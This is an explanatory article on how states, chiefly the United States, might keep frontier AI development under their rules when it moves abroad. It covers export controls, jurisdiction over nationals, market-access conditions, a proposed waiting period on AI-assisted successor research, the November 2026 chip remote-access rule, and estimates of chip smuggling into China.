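# Export controls, jurisdiction over nationals and market access as ways to keep AI development from escaping regulation abroad

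## What it means for a rule to follow AI research abroad

Extraterritorial regulation of artificial intelligence applies one state's AI rules to conduct, people or goods outside that state's territory. It matters most for frontier AI development, the building of models more capable than any that exist, because only a few companies do that work and they could in principle move it abroad. A state has three main kinds of tool for keeping its rules in force after such a move. An export control requires a government licence before listed goods, software or technology go to a given place, person or use. Authority over nationals lets a state bind its own citizens and companies wherever they are. A market-access condition is a requirement that a firm must meet to sell in a territory, wherever the firm is based.

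Interest in these tools comes largely from the objection that if one country restricts frontier AI development, the work will continue in another, and the first country will have given up an industry without making anyone safer. *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, from the legal research group Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), describes the version raised most often in Washington. In that version, Chinese companies already build models near the frontier, so if every lab in Silicon Valley stopped, those companies would catch up and then overtake them, and the danger of a rogue AI would come from a Chinese model instead of an American one. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, accepts part of this objection. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that declining to build AI may simply hand it to authoritarian powers, but he still argued for slowing down.

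The objection conflates the prediction that developers will leave with the prediction that rivals abroad will do the work whether or not anyone leaves.

Developers will leave only if the destination has the chips, staff and money their work needs, and its government does not impose a similar rule. Avoiding the delay must also be worth more to them than the move costs. Finally, the regulating state must lose its power over developers once they have moved. Export controls, authority over nationals and market-access conditions are all attempts to keep that power.

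The prediction about rivals requires only a foreign developer close enough behind to catch up during the delay, with supplies that the regulating state cannot cut off. The longer the delay, the further behind that developer can be. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, a post for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and that the American lead over China is nowhere near that long. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei answers that the United States has other ways to slow China and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. These positions are partly compatible, because a lead of some months could cover a rule that delays development by some months and still be far too short for the slowdown Lifland describes.

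### A waiting period for new models

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, outlined American legislation that would include a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better AI models. Developers already practise mild forms of this, such as having a model write the code that filters training data. According to the passage that Lifland quotes, a developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a new and much stronger model to make later frontier models more capable, and a qualified government agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

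Anthropic has adopted a shorter version for itself. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) reproduces the company's commitment to keep each model that advances the frontier away from capabilities research for the first 14 days after training, "as an experiment". A Reuters report, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026), attributes the gap between 14 and 60 days to pressure on AI labs from investors and competitors. Amodei has said that Anthropic may lengthen the period over time.

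During the 60 days, the proposed rule prohibits only one use of a model, which is developing its successor. The developer may still finish training the model, keep it, study its safety and, as far as this rule goes, sell it. Work on the successor happens on computers the company owns or rents, and outsiders see very little of it.

According to the modelling so far, a developer that escaped a waiting period would avoid a delay of weeks to months. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027 and covering every incremental improvement, would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. For a 14-day wait, the delays are about two weeks and four weeks respectively. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126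 days*, estimate the delay to superintelligence at 126 days for a 60-day rule and 37 days for a 14-day one. They used the AI Futures Project's own model of AI progress, so their broad agreement with Lifland is not independent confirmation. Delays of this size are still plausible, because during the wait researchers would keep using the best model already cleared for research, which is only slightly behind the new one.

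These authors think the delays are too short to make AI safe. Häggström, who wants development to stop altogether, finds the 14-day offer inadequate almost beyond words. But a developer delayed by a few months loses ground to every competitor the rule doesn't cover, at a time when everyone involved expects small leads to grow. The agency can also lengthen the wait, so a company deciding where to put its next data centre will consider the rule it expects in three years, which may require a wait of more than 60 days.

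A 60-day delay is a poor reason to move a whole company, because relocating several thousand people and rebuilding their data centres would very likely take longer than that. Sending a single computing job overseas to avoid the delay could be well worth it, though. Whether the rule drives work abroad therefore depends a good deal on what has to move.

### Four kinds of flight

Flight here means moving restricted AI development to another country to escape a rule. The most complete form is relocation, in which a company moves its headquarters, its managers and most of its researchers, and continues as before under another government. The government it left can no longer inspect its offices, but may still have plenty of leverage through citizens on the staff, subsidiaries and bank accounts that stayed behind, and customers the company wants to keep.

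A company can also stay where it is and run the restricted work on chips abroad. Its engineers copy the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, to a foreign data centre and direct the research from their usual desks. This is the cheapest way to avoid a waiting period and probably the hardest to notice, but it leaves the company and everyone who took part within reach of the home country's police. Whether they have broken the law depends on how the rule is written, mainly on whether it applies to the place where the chips run or to the person who gives the instructions.

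A company may also obey the rule while its researchers do not. A group of them could resign, move abroad and found a new lab under foreign law. Unless they steal the model weights, they start with only what they remember, but experienced researchers remember a great deal. The new lab has never had a legal tie to the country they left, so the founders' citizenship may be the only tie remaining.

Finally, a foreign rival may take over the work without anyone moving abroad. The regulating state ends up in the same position as if the research had moved, because the work goes ahead under a government that permits it. This is the case at issue in the argument about China. It is also the hardest for the law to reach, since the rival's staff may never have been citizens of the regulating state or worked for one of its companies.

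### What frontier research needs

AI research needs chips, skilled people, model weights and know-how, money and customers wherever it is done. A state can use control over each of these to apply its rules abroad, though some are far easier to control than others.

Chips are heavy, expensive physical objects, and LawAI describes them as the main means the United States has of slowing Chinese AI development. It also notes that this approach is limited because a country short of chips can work on better algorithms, which get more out of the chips it has. AI-assisted research, which a waiting period restricts, is a fast way to find such algorithms. A rival that ignores the waiting period may therefore become less constrained by export controls over time.

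Skilled people can move abroad, but they keep their nationality. A model's weights are a file, so anyone with a copy can run the model, and there is no practical way to retrieve a copy once it is abroad. Amodei's September proposals for slowing China accordingly include tighter information security at American labs and action against distillation, the training of a model on a stronger model's outputs. Know-how is even harder to control, because border checks cannot detect what an engineer remembers.

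Funding from public investors is slow to move abroad. Anthropic held its initial public offering in November 2026, and a company whose shares trade on an American exchange has obligations under American securities law even if its laboratory is elsewhere. Customers hardly move at all, so a company that relocates from California will still want to sell to American banks and hospitals unless someone else is paying for its chips.

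### Where the authority comes from

Lawyers distinguish prescriptive jurisdiction, the authority to make a rule for some conduct, from enforcement jurisdiction, the authority and practical ability to make people obey it. The classic text on both is *The Case of the S.S. Lotus*, a 1927 judgment of the Permanent Court of International Justice. A French steamer had collided with a Turkish one on the high seas, killing eight Turkish sailors and passengers. Turkey prosecuted a French officer, and France denied that it had jurisdiction to do so. The court held that states have wide discretion to apply their laws, in their own courts, to persons, property and acts abroad, but that a state may not, without a rule permitting it, "exercise its power in any form in the territory of another State", for example by making an arrest there.

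The permissive half of that ruling has few supporters today. Serdy (2026), a Southampton blog post defending the judgment, concedes that supporting it can feel close to socially unacceptable among international lawyers, and that states later reversed its specific result by treaty. The other half, which prohibits a state from acting inside another country, is not in serious doubt. Before legislating about conduct abroad, a prudent legislature looks for a recognised link between its country and that conduct. The links that matter for AI are territory, nationality and effects.

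Territory is the simplest basis for jurisdiction. The United States can apply a waiting period to a data centre in Texas regardless of who owns it. Congress could also forbid an engineer in San Francisco from giving instructions that chips in Malaysia carry out, because part of that conduct happens in California.

A country can bind its citizens by law even after they move abroad. Harry Blackmer, an American who had moved to France in 1924, ignored two subpoenas to testify at a criminal trial in Washington. In *Blackmer v. United States* (1932), the U.S. Supreme Court held that he still owed allegiance to the United States and that American laws written to cover citizens abroad still bound him. By the same reasoning, Congress could forbid an American researcher at a lab in Abu Dhabi from breaking the waiting period, if the statute covered citizens there.

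The most ambitious link a state can claim is the effect of foreign conduct within its borders, and the United States would need this link to reach a foreign rival with no American staff. The leading American case is the Second Circuit's *United States v. Aluminum Co. of America* (1945), known as *Alcoa*. The American company had transferred most of its foreign properties to a Canadian company owned by the same shareholders, and the Canadian company joined a cartel with European producers. Judge Learned Hand wrote that a state may impose liability even on foreigners for conduct abroad that has consequences inside its borders. The cartel's 1936 agreement was therefore unlawful if its members intended it to affect American imports and it did affect them.

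A waiting period fits this doctrine awkwardly. Suppose a lab in another country puts a new model to work on its successor on the third day. This has had no effect in the United States yet, and may never have one. The rule is meant to prevent a harm that may come two models later. Hand inferred an effect from the restriction of supply, without requiring proof that American prices had moved. A government could ask a court to infer greater danger at home from faster self-improvement abroad, but that is a much larger step than Hand's inference about aluminium ingots. If the foreign model later broke into American computers, the effects argument would be much stronger, but the waiting period would have failed.

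American law adds a complication because courts presume that Congress legislates only for the United States. The U.S. Supreme Court stated the rule in *Morrison v. National Australia Bank Ltd* (2010): "When a statute gives no clear indication of an extraterritorial application, it has none." Australian investors had sued an Australian bank over alleged deception at its Florida subsidiary. They lost because the securities statute covered only share transactions on American exchanges or elsewhere in the United States, and theirs had taken place in Australia.

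Six years later, the U.S. Supreme Court turned this into a two-step procedure in *RJR Nabisco, Inc. v. European Community* (2016). The European Community had sued a cigarette manufacturer under the American racketeering statute, alleging money laundering, among other things. Under the procedure, judges first ask whether the statute clearly and affirmatively indicates that it applies abroad. If it does not, they identify the statute's "focus" and ask whether the conduct relevant to that focus took place in the United States. *Throwback Thursday* (2026), from the Transnational Litigation Blog, explains that a 2023 decision, *Abitron*, tightened the second step. Even if the harm that concerned Congress occurs in the United States, a statute without that clear indication applies only if some of the relevant conduct also happened there.

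A waiting period that said only "no developer may" would probably not apply abroad. A court would treat the use of the model as the rule's focus, find that the use took place abroad, and dismiss the case. But the presumption against extraterritoriality is a rule for reading statutes and does not limit what Congress may enact. Congress has already extended the law against money laundering to US nationals who act abroad, and it could do the same with a waiting period.

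### From making the rule to enforcing it

A rule that covers people abroad is easier to write than to enforce. Blackmer stayed in Paris, but the American court could fine him $30,000 for each of the two subpoenas he ignored and take the money from property he still had in the United States. If he had sold everything before he left, the judgment would have been just as valid but much harder to collect. An AI researcher who moves abroad but keeps a house in Palo Alto is in Blackmer's position, while a new foreign lab with foreign investors and no American assets may have nothing for a court to take.

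Officials cannot stop a computing job in another country's data centre without that country's consent. A state that wants to regulate AI research abroad therefore has to use something that people there want from it or have left behind in it. Export controls, jurisdiction over nationals and market access each rely on a different thing of this kind.

Export controls apply to goods, so the United States can refuse chips to a foreign lab without having any legal tie to it. These controls, including a US chip rule of November 2026, can therefore affect foreign rivals as well as companies that have moved abroad. They are a blunt way to enforce a waiting period, because a chip works the same way regardless of the age of the model running on it. The export licence would have to include the waiting period as a condition, and someone would have to check that it was met.

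A government can use its authority over nationals, both people and companies, to forbid the specific act of using a new model to develop its successor. This authority still applies to founders who relocate and engineers who resign, but it does not apply to a rival with no Americans involved.

Market-access conditions apply to any developer that wants to sell in a market, whatever its nationality. The Brussels effect, the spread of EU rules abroad, is the best-known sign that such conditions can change what firms do elsewhere. But a waiting period governs what a developer does with a model internally, often before it has anything to sell, and a lab that relies on government funding doesn't have to sell anything.

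## How US export controls reach chips outside the United States

An Nvidia H100, the chip used for much of the AI training of 2023 and 2024, can go from a factory in Taiwan to a data centre in Malaysia without entering the United States. Even if foreign companies own both the factory and the data centre, US law governs who may receive the chip and, since 19 November 2026, sometimes also on whose behalf it may be used.

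The authority to control chips abroad comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Act puts the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security in charge of licensing commercial goods that also have military uses (Cremean 2025, *AI Export Controls*). The bureau writes the Export Administration Regulations and keeps the Commerce Control List, which gives each type of restricted item a classification number. Because the Act refers expressly to re-exports and foreign persons, the presumption against extraterritoriality, under which the investors in *Morrison* lost, is not much of an obstacle. According to Cremean, courts also tend to uphold agencies' decisions about exports.

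### From a Taiwanese factory to a Malaysian data centre

Two entries on the control list matter most for AI. Entry 3A090 covers advanced chips, and 4A090 covers computers and circuit boards that contain them. Both depend on total processing performance (TPP), the measure of chip power in US export rules:

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second) × (bit length of the numbers)

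A multiply-accumulate operation is one multiplication followed by one addition, which is why the formula has a 2. Manufacturers usually count the two steps separately, so multiplying the speed on the data sheet by the bit length gives the same score as the formula. Nvidia advertises about 989 trillion operations per second for the H100 on 16-bit numbers, and 989 × 16 is roughly 15,800. The chip is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so its score there is the same. If a chip's score varies with bit length, the highest one counts.

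A chip falls under the stricter part of 3A090 if its total processing performance (TPP) is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and it delivers at least 5.92 TPP per square millimetre of silicon. The second test stops designers from avoiding the limit by selling more, smaller chips. Nvidia's H20, made for the Chinese market, has a TPP of about 2,400 and was slow enough to stay outside the entry. These limits date from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which the bureau presented as a way to restrict China's access to technology for modernising its armed forces.

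An entry on the list applies to a chip only if the chip is also "subject to" the regulations. Anything inside the United States is subject to them, and so is anything of American origin, wherever it is. An H100 from a Taiwanese factory is neither, so the bureau needs another basis for jurisdiction over it.

One possible basis for control is the de minimis rule, which covers a foreign-made product if controlled American parts make up more than a set share of its value, usually 25%. Suppose a Taiwanese firm sells a server for $300,000, and the server contains $100,000 worth of controlled chips made in Arizona. The chips are a third of the server's value, so the server is subject to the regulations. The rule works badly for chips made in Taiwan, because it counts the value of American components but not of American designs. An Nvidia chip made there may contain hardly any American hardware,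 even though Nvidia's design is worth far more than the silicon.

The foreign direct product rule fills that gap by bringing foreign goods under US control because of the technology used to make them. The version for advanced computing, section 734.9(h) of the regulations, applies to a chip or computer that meets the performance limits in 3A090 or 4A090. The item must also be the direct product of certain American software or technology, or come from a plant where a major piece of equipment is the product of such technology. An H100 qualifies because its designers use American software and the factory that makes it uses many American machines. The rule also specifies destinations, and according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, it now applies to such chips whatever country they are going to.

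Once the chip is subject to the regulations, it stays subject to them as it changes hands. Shipping it from Taiwan to Malaysia counts as a re-export. If the Malaysian buyer sells it to another company in Malaysia, that is an in-country transfer, which the regulations define as a change in an item's end use or end user within one foreign country. A transfer can therefore take place without the chip being moved.

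Whether a shipment subject to the regulations needs a licence depends on the destination, the recipient and the use. Until November 2026 an ordinary Malaysian company could receive H100s without a licence, but the Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese company could not. The subsidiary was caught by a headquarters test, which depends on where a company or its ultimate parent is based, not on where it operates. CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) traces this test to 17 November 2023. The test covers companies based in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the regulations' name for countries under a US arms embargo, which include China.

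Hogan Lovells' *BIS's New Enforcement Guidance Clarifies License Requirement for Exports* recounts that the bureau first placed the headquarters test in one section of the regulations, then moved it to another as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme of January 2025 that the bureau never enforced. When the bureau announced in May 2025 that it would drop that scheme, exporters could reasonably wonder whether the test still applied. The bureau did not confirm that it did until 31 May 2026. It still allowed data centres that might have received chips without the required licence to keep using them until further notice.

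How much a licence requirement restricts exports depends on how the Bureau of Industry and Security treats applications. In January 2026, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made certain chips bound for China eligible for case-by-case review. Ten months later, the bureau made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips in other countries. If chip licences were used to enforce a waiting period, the policy would likely change about as often.

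### Why foreign chipmakers comply

A foreign factory complies with these rules, which it could in theory ignore, because it needs things that only a few countries supply. Nvidia designs its chips in California with software from American companies such as Synopsys and Cadence. TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that makes most of the world's leading AI chips, prints the circuits with machines from the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography equipment that the newest chips need. TSMC also relies on American machines from Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA for other steps. These machines need spare parts and servicing for as long as they run.

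A factory that broke the rules would therefore risk much more than a fine. The bureau can put a foreign company on the Entity List, after which suppliers need a licence to send it goods subject to the regulations. A chip factory could then lose the parts and software updates that keep production going. A proposed amendment that the House Rules Committee (2026) posted in June attributes the advantage in chip technology, including the equipment and software for designing and producing advanced chips, to the United States "and its allies". The allies matter because the US government can't withhold a Dutch machine as easily as an American one. It has relied partly on the American parts inside ASML's machines and partly on persuading the Dutch government to impose its own licence requirements.

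In 2020, the United States extended the foreign direct product rule to chips that foreign factories made for Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. Huawei was among TSMC's largest customers, but TSMC stopped taking its orders and ended shipments that September. This is good evidence that the rule can bind a foreign company even when it has a great deal to lose by complying.

It is weaker evidence about a company that Washington has already cut off. SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, also uses American equipment, so in principle the rule covers the AI chips it makes for Huawei. In May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security warned that using those chips could break US law, but Huawei went on selling them. The bureau had prescriptive jurisdiction over both chipmakers' factories, but only TSMC still had something to lose by ignoring the rule. Each new restriction also gives China another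 reason to build a supply chain without American parts, which would eventually put its chips outside the rule. The bureau tried to delay that in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) by adding further direct product rules while tightening the controls on chipmaking equipment.

A factory that wants to comply can still break the rule by accident, because a customer may disguise what a chip is for. To address this, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) requires chip factories and packaging companies to presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted data-centre chip. The presumption does not apply if the chip's designer has approved or authorised status, or if the companies can overcome it in another way, for example by confirming that the chip has too few transistors.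 The ordinary ceiling was 30 billion, and an H100 has 80 billion. Transistor count is a useful test because a factory can check it without relying on the customer's word.

Cremean doubts that controls on AI hardware achieve much, even when the government runs them efficiently, and thinks they may be counterproductive in the long run because of how they affect chip development at home and abroad. This argument concerns whether the controls slow China down over many years. For a waiting period of a few months, the question is instead whether a state can use chips to influence a particular developer soon enough.

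### Renting a chip instead of buying it

For most of the controls' history, the easiest way round them was to use chips outside China. A Chinese company that could not legally buy an advanced Nvidia chip could rent time on one in another country, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole* explains. Firms such as Megaspeed International built data centres across Southeast Asia with billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and sold the capacity to Chinese technology companies.

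This was possible because export law regulates the movement of things, and a rented chip stays where it is while the customer sends it instructions over a network and gets results back. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, traces the government's position to a January 2009 advisory opinion, in which the bureau concluded that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the regulations. The bureau reaffirmed this in 2014. At that time most people thought of cloud computing as a way to store files or run office software, and the bureau had little reason to see it as a substitute for owning a supercomputer.

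The Remote Access Security Act would amend the 2018 Act so that the bureau could regulate a foreign person's access to a controlled chip over a network, alongside exports, re-exports and in-country transfers. The House of Representatives passed the bill by an overwhelming majority in mid-January 2026 and sent it to the Senate, as Li reported in *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*. The November rule does not depend on the bill, because the bureau used its existing power over shipments and transfers of chips to attach a condition about who would use them.

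The two approaches differ most for chips inside the United States. A chip that stays in a Virginia data centre has not been exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country, so renting it to a Chinese company appears to fall outside the November rule. The Act would cover that rental. It would do much less to stop Americans from moving AI development abroad to escape regulation, because it concerns access by foreign persons, and an engineer in San Francisco who logs in to a Malaysian data centre is not a foreign person.

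### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November as an interim final rule, so it applies while the public comments on it. Its central provision, the new section 744.24, requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips with "knowledge" that they are for a data centre that will provide a significant volume of computing power to a company based in Macau or a D:5 country. The requirement also covers computing power for companies whose ultimate parent is based there. Under these regulations, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, so an exporter who avoids asking can still need a licence.

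This second headquarters test applies to the data centre's customers. The 2023 test would stop a Shenzhen company from taking delivery of H100s through a subsidiary in Kuala Lumpur. Under the new test, the subsidiary also can't rent large amounts of computing from an independent Malaysian operator unless the party supplying the chips has a licence. The same applies wherever the data centre is, including in Norway or Brazil. The bureau will consider licence applications case by case.

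"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total. According to Morrison Foerster, the limit applies to a single data centre or to several "linked" ones, which share resources, balance workloads and copy data over a network so as to work as one. An operator therefore can't avoid the limit by splitting a large cluster between two buildings and still running them together. Data centres that aren't linked count separately.

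The control covers the chips in 3A090 (except separate high-bandwidth memory), the computers in 4A090, and certain related products, software and technology. It has no de minimis level, so a covered American chip remains under the control even when it makes up only a small part of the value of a foreign machine.

The rules specifically cover changes of use. A data centre might buy chips to serve a Malaysian bank and later rent them to a company in Beijing. Under section 744.24, the owner, the operator or whoever else makes the change then needs a licence, even if they had no part in the original purchase. The definition of an in-country transfer is broad enough that putting an installed chip to a new end use can count as one, so the bureau can require a licence for chips that left the factory years ago.

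An operator that was already serving Chinese customers before the rule came out is a harder case, because it hasn't changed anything. Such operators have 90 days from the effective date, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. Those that continue without one will "face future export restrictions". Because the threat concerns the next order of chips, it should work well on an operator that plans to expand, but not on one that already has all the chips it wants. Morrison Foerster also says that some of the bureau's statements about whether earlier arrangements of this kind were legal are contestable.

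The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. The bureau says it exempted these systems because they don't pose the same threat to national security.

A separate provision requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within one of those countries, whoever the eventual customer is. The bureau considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal, and the Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the party shipping or transferring the chips reports the transaction.

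The rule also makes it harder for chip factories and packaging companies to overcome the presumption that an advanced chip is restricted, depending on where the chip's designer or the designer's ultimate parent is based. TechSpot expects this to make it more difficult for Chinese designers to work with TSMC. Without this change, a Chinese company that could no longer rent Nvidia's chips might have designed its own and had them made in Taiwan. The rule also formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule, along with its control on exporting model weights.

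Private companies will do much of the enforcement. Data centres, foreign chip factories and exporters must investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect ownership or control from D:5 countries and Macau. The bureau has also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter chip licensing. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Extends Advanced Computing Controls to Data Centers Worldwide* (2026), Singapore's ministries responded that they "do not condone" companies using ties to Singapore to get round other countries' export controls, and that they were consulting the affected businesses.

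The Bureau of Industry and Security may not enforce the rule steadily. Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), attributes the drafting to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. TechSpot reports that Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, called this unprecedented and took it as a sign that the Commerce Department had resisted until the White House forced it to publish. If McGuire is right, the licence applications will go to an agency that did not want the rule. A later administration could also withdraw the rule, as this one withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule.

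### How many chips the limit allows

A total TPP of twelve million is equivalent to about 758 H100 chips, which would fit in 95 standard eight-chip servers. It takes far fewer newer chips to reach that total. The figures below are based on Nvidia's published or announced speeds and exclude the faster mode that skips zeros in the data, as the regulations do.

| Nvidia chip | Speed used (trillion operations per second) | TPP | Chips within the limit |
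|---|---|---|---|
| H100 (2022) | 989 at 16 bits | about 15,800 | about 758 |
| B200 (2024) | 4,500 at 8 bits | 36,000 | 333 |
| Blackwell Ultra, in its fastest version (2025) | 15,000 at 4 bits | 60,000 | 200 |
| Rubin (2026) | 35,000 at 4 bits | 140,000 | 85 |

Nvidia sells its Rubin chips in racks of 72, so a Chinese customer could rent one rack, but not two, from a data centre without triggering the control. TPP is a rough guide to usefulness, though. Blackwell Ultra's high TPP comes from 4-bit arithmetic, which suits running a finished model better than most kinds of training. At 8 bits its TPP would be about 40,000, and the limit would allow 300 chips.

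Frontier training clusters are far above the limit. Colossus, the data centre that the AI company xAI opened in Memphis in 2024, started with 100,000 H100s, or nearly 1.6 billion TPP. That is about 130 times the limit, and developers have built larger clusters since. A Chinese company that stayed below the limit at every data centre it used could not do a training run anywhere near that size.

The limit would have slowed a smaller project like DeepSeek's V3 model without preventing it. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported training V3, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with the same TPP but slower connections between chips. That is about 2.7 times the limit. The final run took 2.8 million chip-hours, so 758 H800s could have finished it in about five months instead of two. V3 was close to the frontier when it came out and is now two years old.

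The limit also looks strict compared with what the Biden administration treated as a small amount. Faegre Drinker (2025) describe an exception in the AI Diffusion Rule for "low amounts of compute", which allowed an eligible recipient up to 26,900,000 TPP a year. That is about 1,700 H100s, more than twice the new limit. The comparison is imperfect because the earlier figure capped the chips a recipient could buy each year, while the new one caps the computing power a data centre provides. The earlier exception was also meant for different recipients.

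For research on a model's successor, the limit's weak point is probably that it only adds chips together across sites that are linked. A single large training run needs chips that exchange data constantly, so spreading it over several sites would link them. But much AI research consists of separate experiments, each far smaller than the final run. A developer could run experiments on 80 Rubin chips in each of ten unconnected data centres and combine the results on a laptop. Arranging contracts with ten operators would be inconvenient, and some operators might ask questions, but the limit alone would not prevent this.

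### What the rule means for American labs

Supporters of this rule were thinking about China. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, welcomed it in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) as a message to the party. The rule restricts China's access to computing power. It was not meant to stop American companies from moving their own work abroad, and it mostly doesn't.

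If Congress enacted a 60-day waiting period that applied only to computing inside the United States, a San Francisco lab could send its successor research to Malaysia and run it on 100,000 chips without breaking an export rule. Section 744.24 would not apply, because the lab is headquartered in California and the limit on computing power covers only customers tied to Macau or a D:5 country. The lab could get new chips for its Malaysian site under the exemption for American companies, and the supplier would file a report. If the chips were already there, the lab may not need any new transaction.

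The exemption makes commercial sense, since the government wants American cloud companies to win business in Southeast Asia. A regulator worried about AI developers moving abroad could at least use the reports to see where American companies are adding chips in those five countries, though not which models run on them. A Malaysian operator that rents chips to a lab would probably need a licence to buy more, because it isn't American, but that requirement wouldn't affect the chips it already has.

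If a lab moved its whole company abroad, its access to chips would depend mainly on the country it chose. A lab that moved its headquarters and parent company to Singapore would lose the American exemption and need licences for new chips in the five listed countries. If it moved to Canada or Britain instead, it could buy chips there as freely as any local firm. The Commerce Secretary could add the new host to the list of countries that need licences, but the stated ground for listing is a risk of diversion, and it would be hard to justify calling Canada a diversion risk because an American lab had moved to Toronto. A new lab that former employees started abroad would be in the same position.

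A headquarters test applies to a company wherever it rents chips, but the company can escape it by moving its headquarters. The November rule partly guards against this by requiring suppliers to check ownership and control as well as the registered address. To be effective against American companies that move abroad, a test would have to depend on something they can't change by filing papers in another country, such as where they trained their earlier models or what they are doing with the new one.

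Existing law would support such a test. The foreign direct product rule already covers advanced chips worldwide, including those that currently need no licence, so the bureau would not have to extend its jurisdiction. It could write a new end-use control, modelled on section 744.24, that requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre serving a developer that does not observe the waiting period. The provision on changes of use could cover chips already in place. The bureau would have to justify the control on national security or foreign policy grounds, and it would probably succeed because courts usually defer to such decisions.

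Compliance would be much harder to check than under the present rule. A data-centre operator can look up who owns a customer and count the chips that the customer rents, but it generally can't tell whether a job is testing a new model's safety, which the waiting period allows, or using the model to design its successor. The exemption for recommender systems shows that the bureau is willing to distinguish between uses of the same chip, but showing videos to shoppers looks quite unlike frontier research. Safety testing is harder to distinguish from successor research because both can involve the same staff and the same model on the same day.

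Timing also limits the bureau's main threat against a foreign data centre, which is to refuse it chips in future. Chips that are already running stay useful for years. The threat is serious for a lab that leaves permanently, because Rubin has almost nine times the TPP of the H100, and a lab that could not buy new chips would fall well behind within one or two product generations. But a lab that only wants to skip a 60-day wait can finish the job on the chips it has, long before it needs more.

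## How much restricted computing power gets through

Since October 2022 the United States has tried to keep advanced AI chips from Chinese developers. Those controls are the best evidence on whether a state can deny computing power to people beyond its borders, but they are aimed at a rival country. Chinese developers have never been under American authority, their government wants them to succeed, and they can buy chips from domestic suppliers such as Huawei. A lab that moved from San Francisco to Toronto would have no comparable domestic supplier, but under present rules it could buy Nvidia's chips legally. The United States has therefore yet to try withholding chips from a company that moved to escape regulation.

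### Counting smuggled chips

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so researchers extrapolate from the cases that come to light. The most detailed attempt is *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing. Its median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip, measured in 8-bit operations per second. The median is about a third of all the computing power inside China, and about as much as xAI had at the time.

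Epoch AI blended two estimates to reach this figure. One starts from indictments and press investigations covering 2024 and 2025, which allege that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents were diverted or missing. The researchers reduced that number to allow for false allegations and for chips that never reached China, then scaled it up to include undetected diversion. They guessed that about a quarter of diversion is detected, partly because detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud are similar. This produced a median estimate of about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

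The other estimate starts from the grey market in China, where reporters have found dozens of dealers. It multiplies the number of dealers by the number of chips each sells in a year, which could be about 200 to 12,000. It also allows for buyers who arrange their own smuggling, and its median is about 700,000 chips.

Estimates of how many chips are diverted depend most on a guess about what share investigators find. The known cases would include most diverted chips if that share is 80%, but only a small sample if it is 10%. Epoch AI concedes that the evidence can't show which figure is closer to the truth.

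Two other estimates are lower than Epoch AI's but broadly agree with it. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) put the 2024 total at around 140,000 chips, compared with Epoch AI's median of 169,000. The CNAS figure would be about 10% of the computing power for training models that China acquired that year, though the share could be anywhere from 1% to 40%. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* (spring 2026) estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, which is within Epoch AI's range for the same period. ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure from CNAS, and Epoch AI modelled the grey market largely as CNAS had, so the agreement is only limited evidence that the estimates are right. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 also rose from 240,000 to 312,000 when a single prosecution became public.

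Customs records are a more independent check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Selling restricted chips is legal inside China, so an importer there has little reason to hide them from Chinese customs. Bad record-keeping could explain part of the gap, but probably not $3 billion of it.

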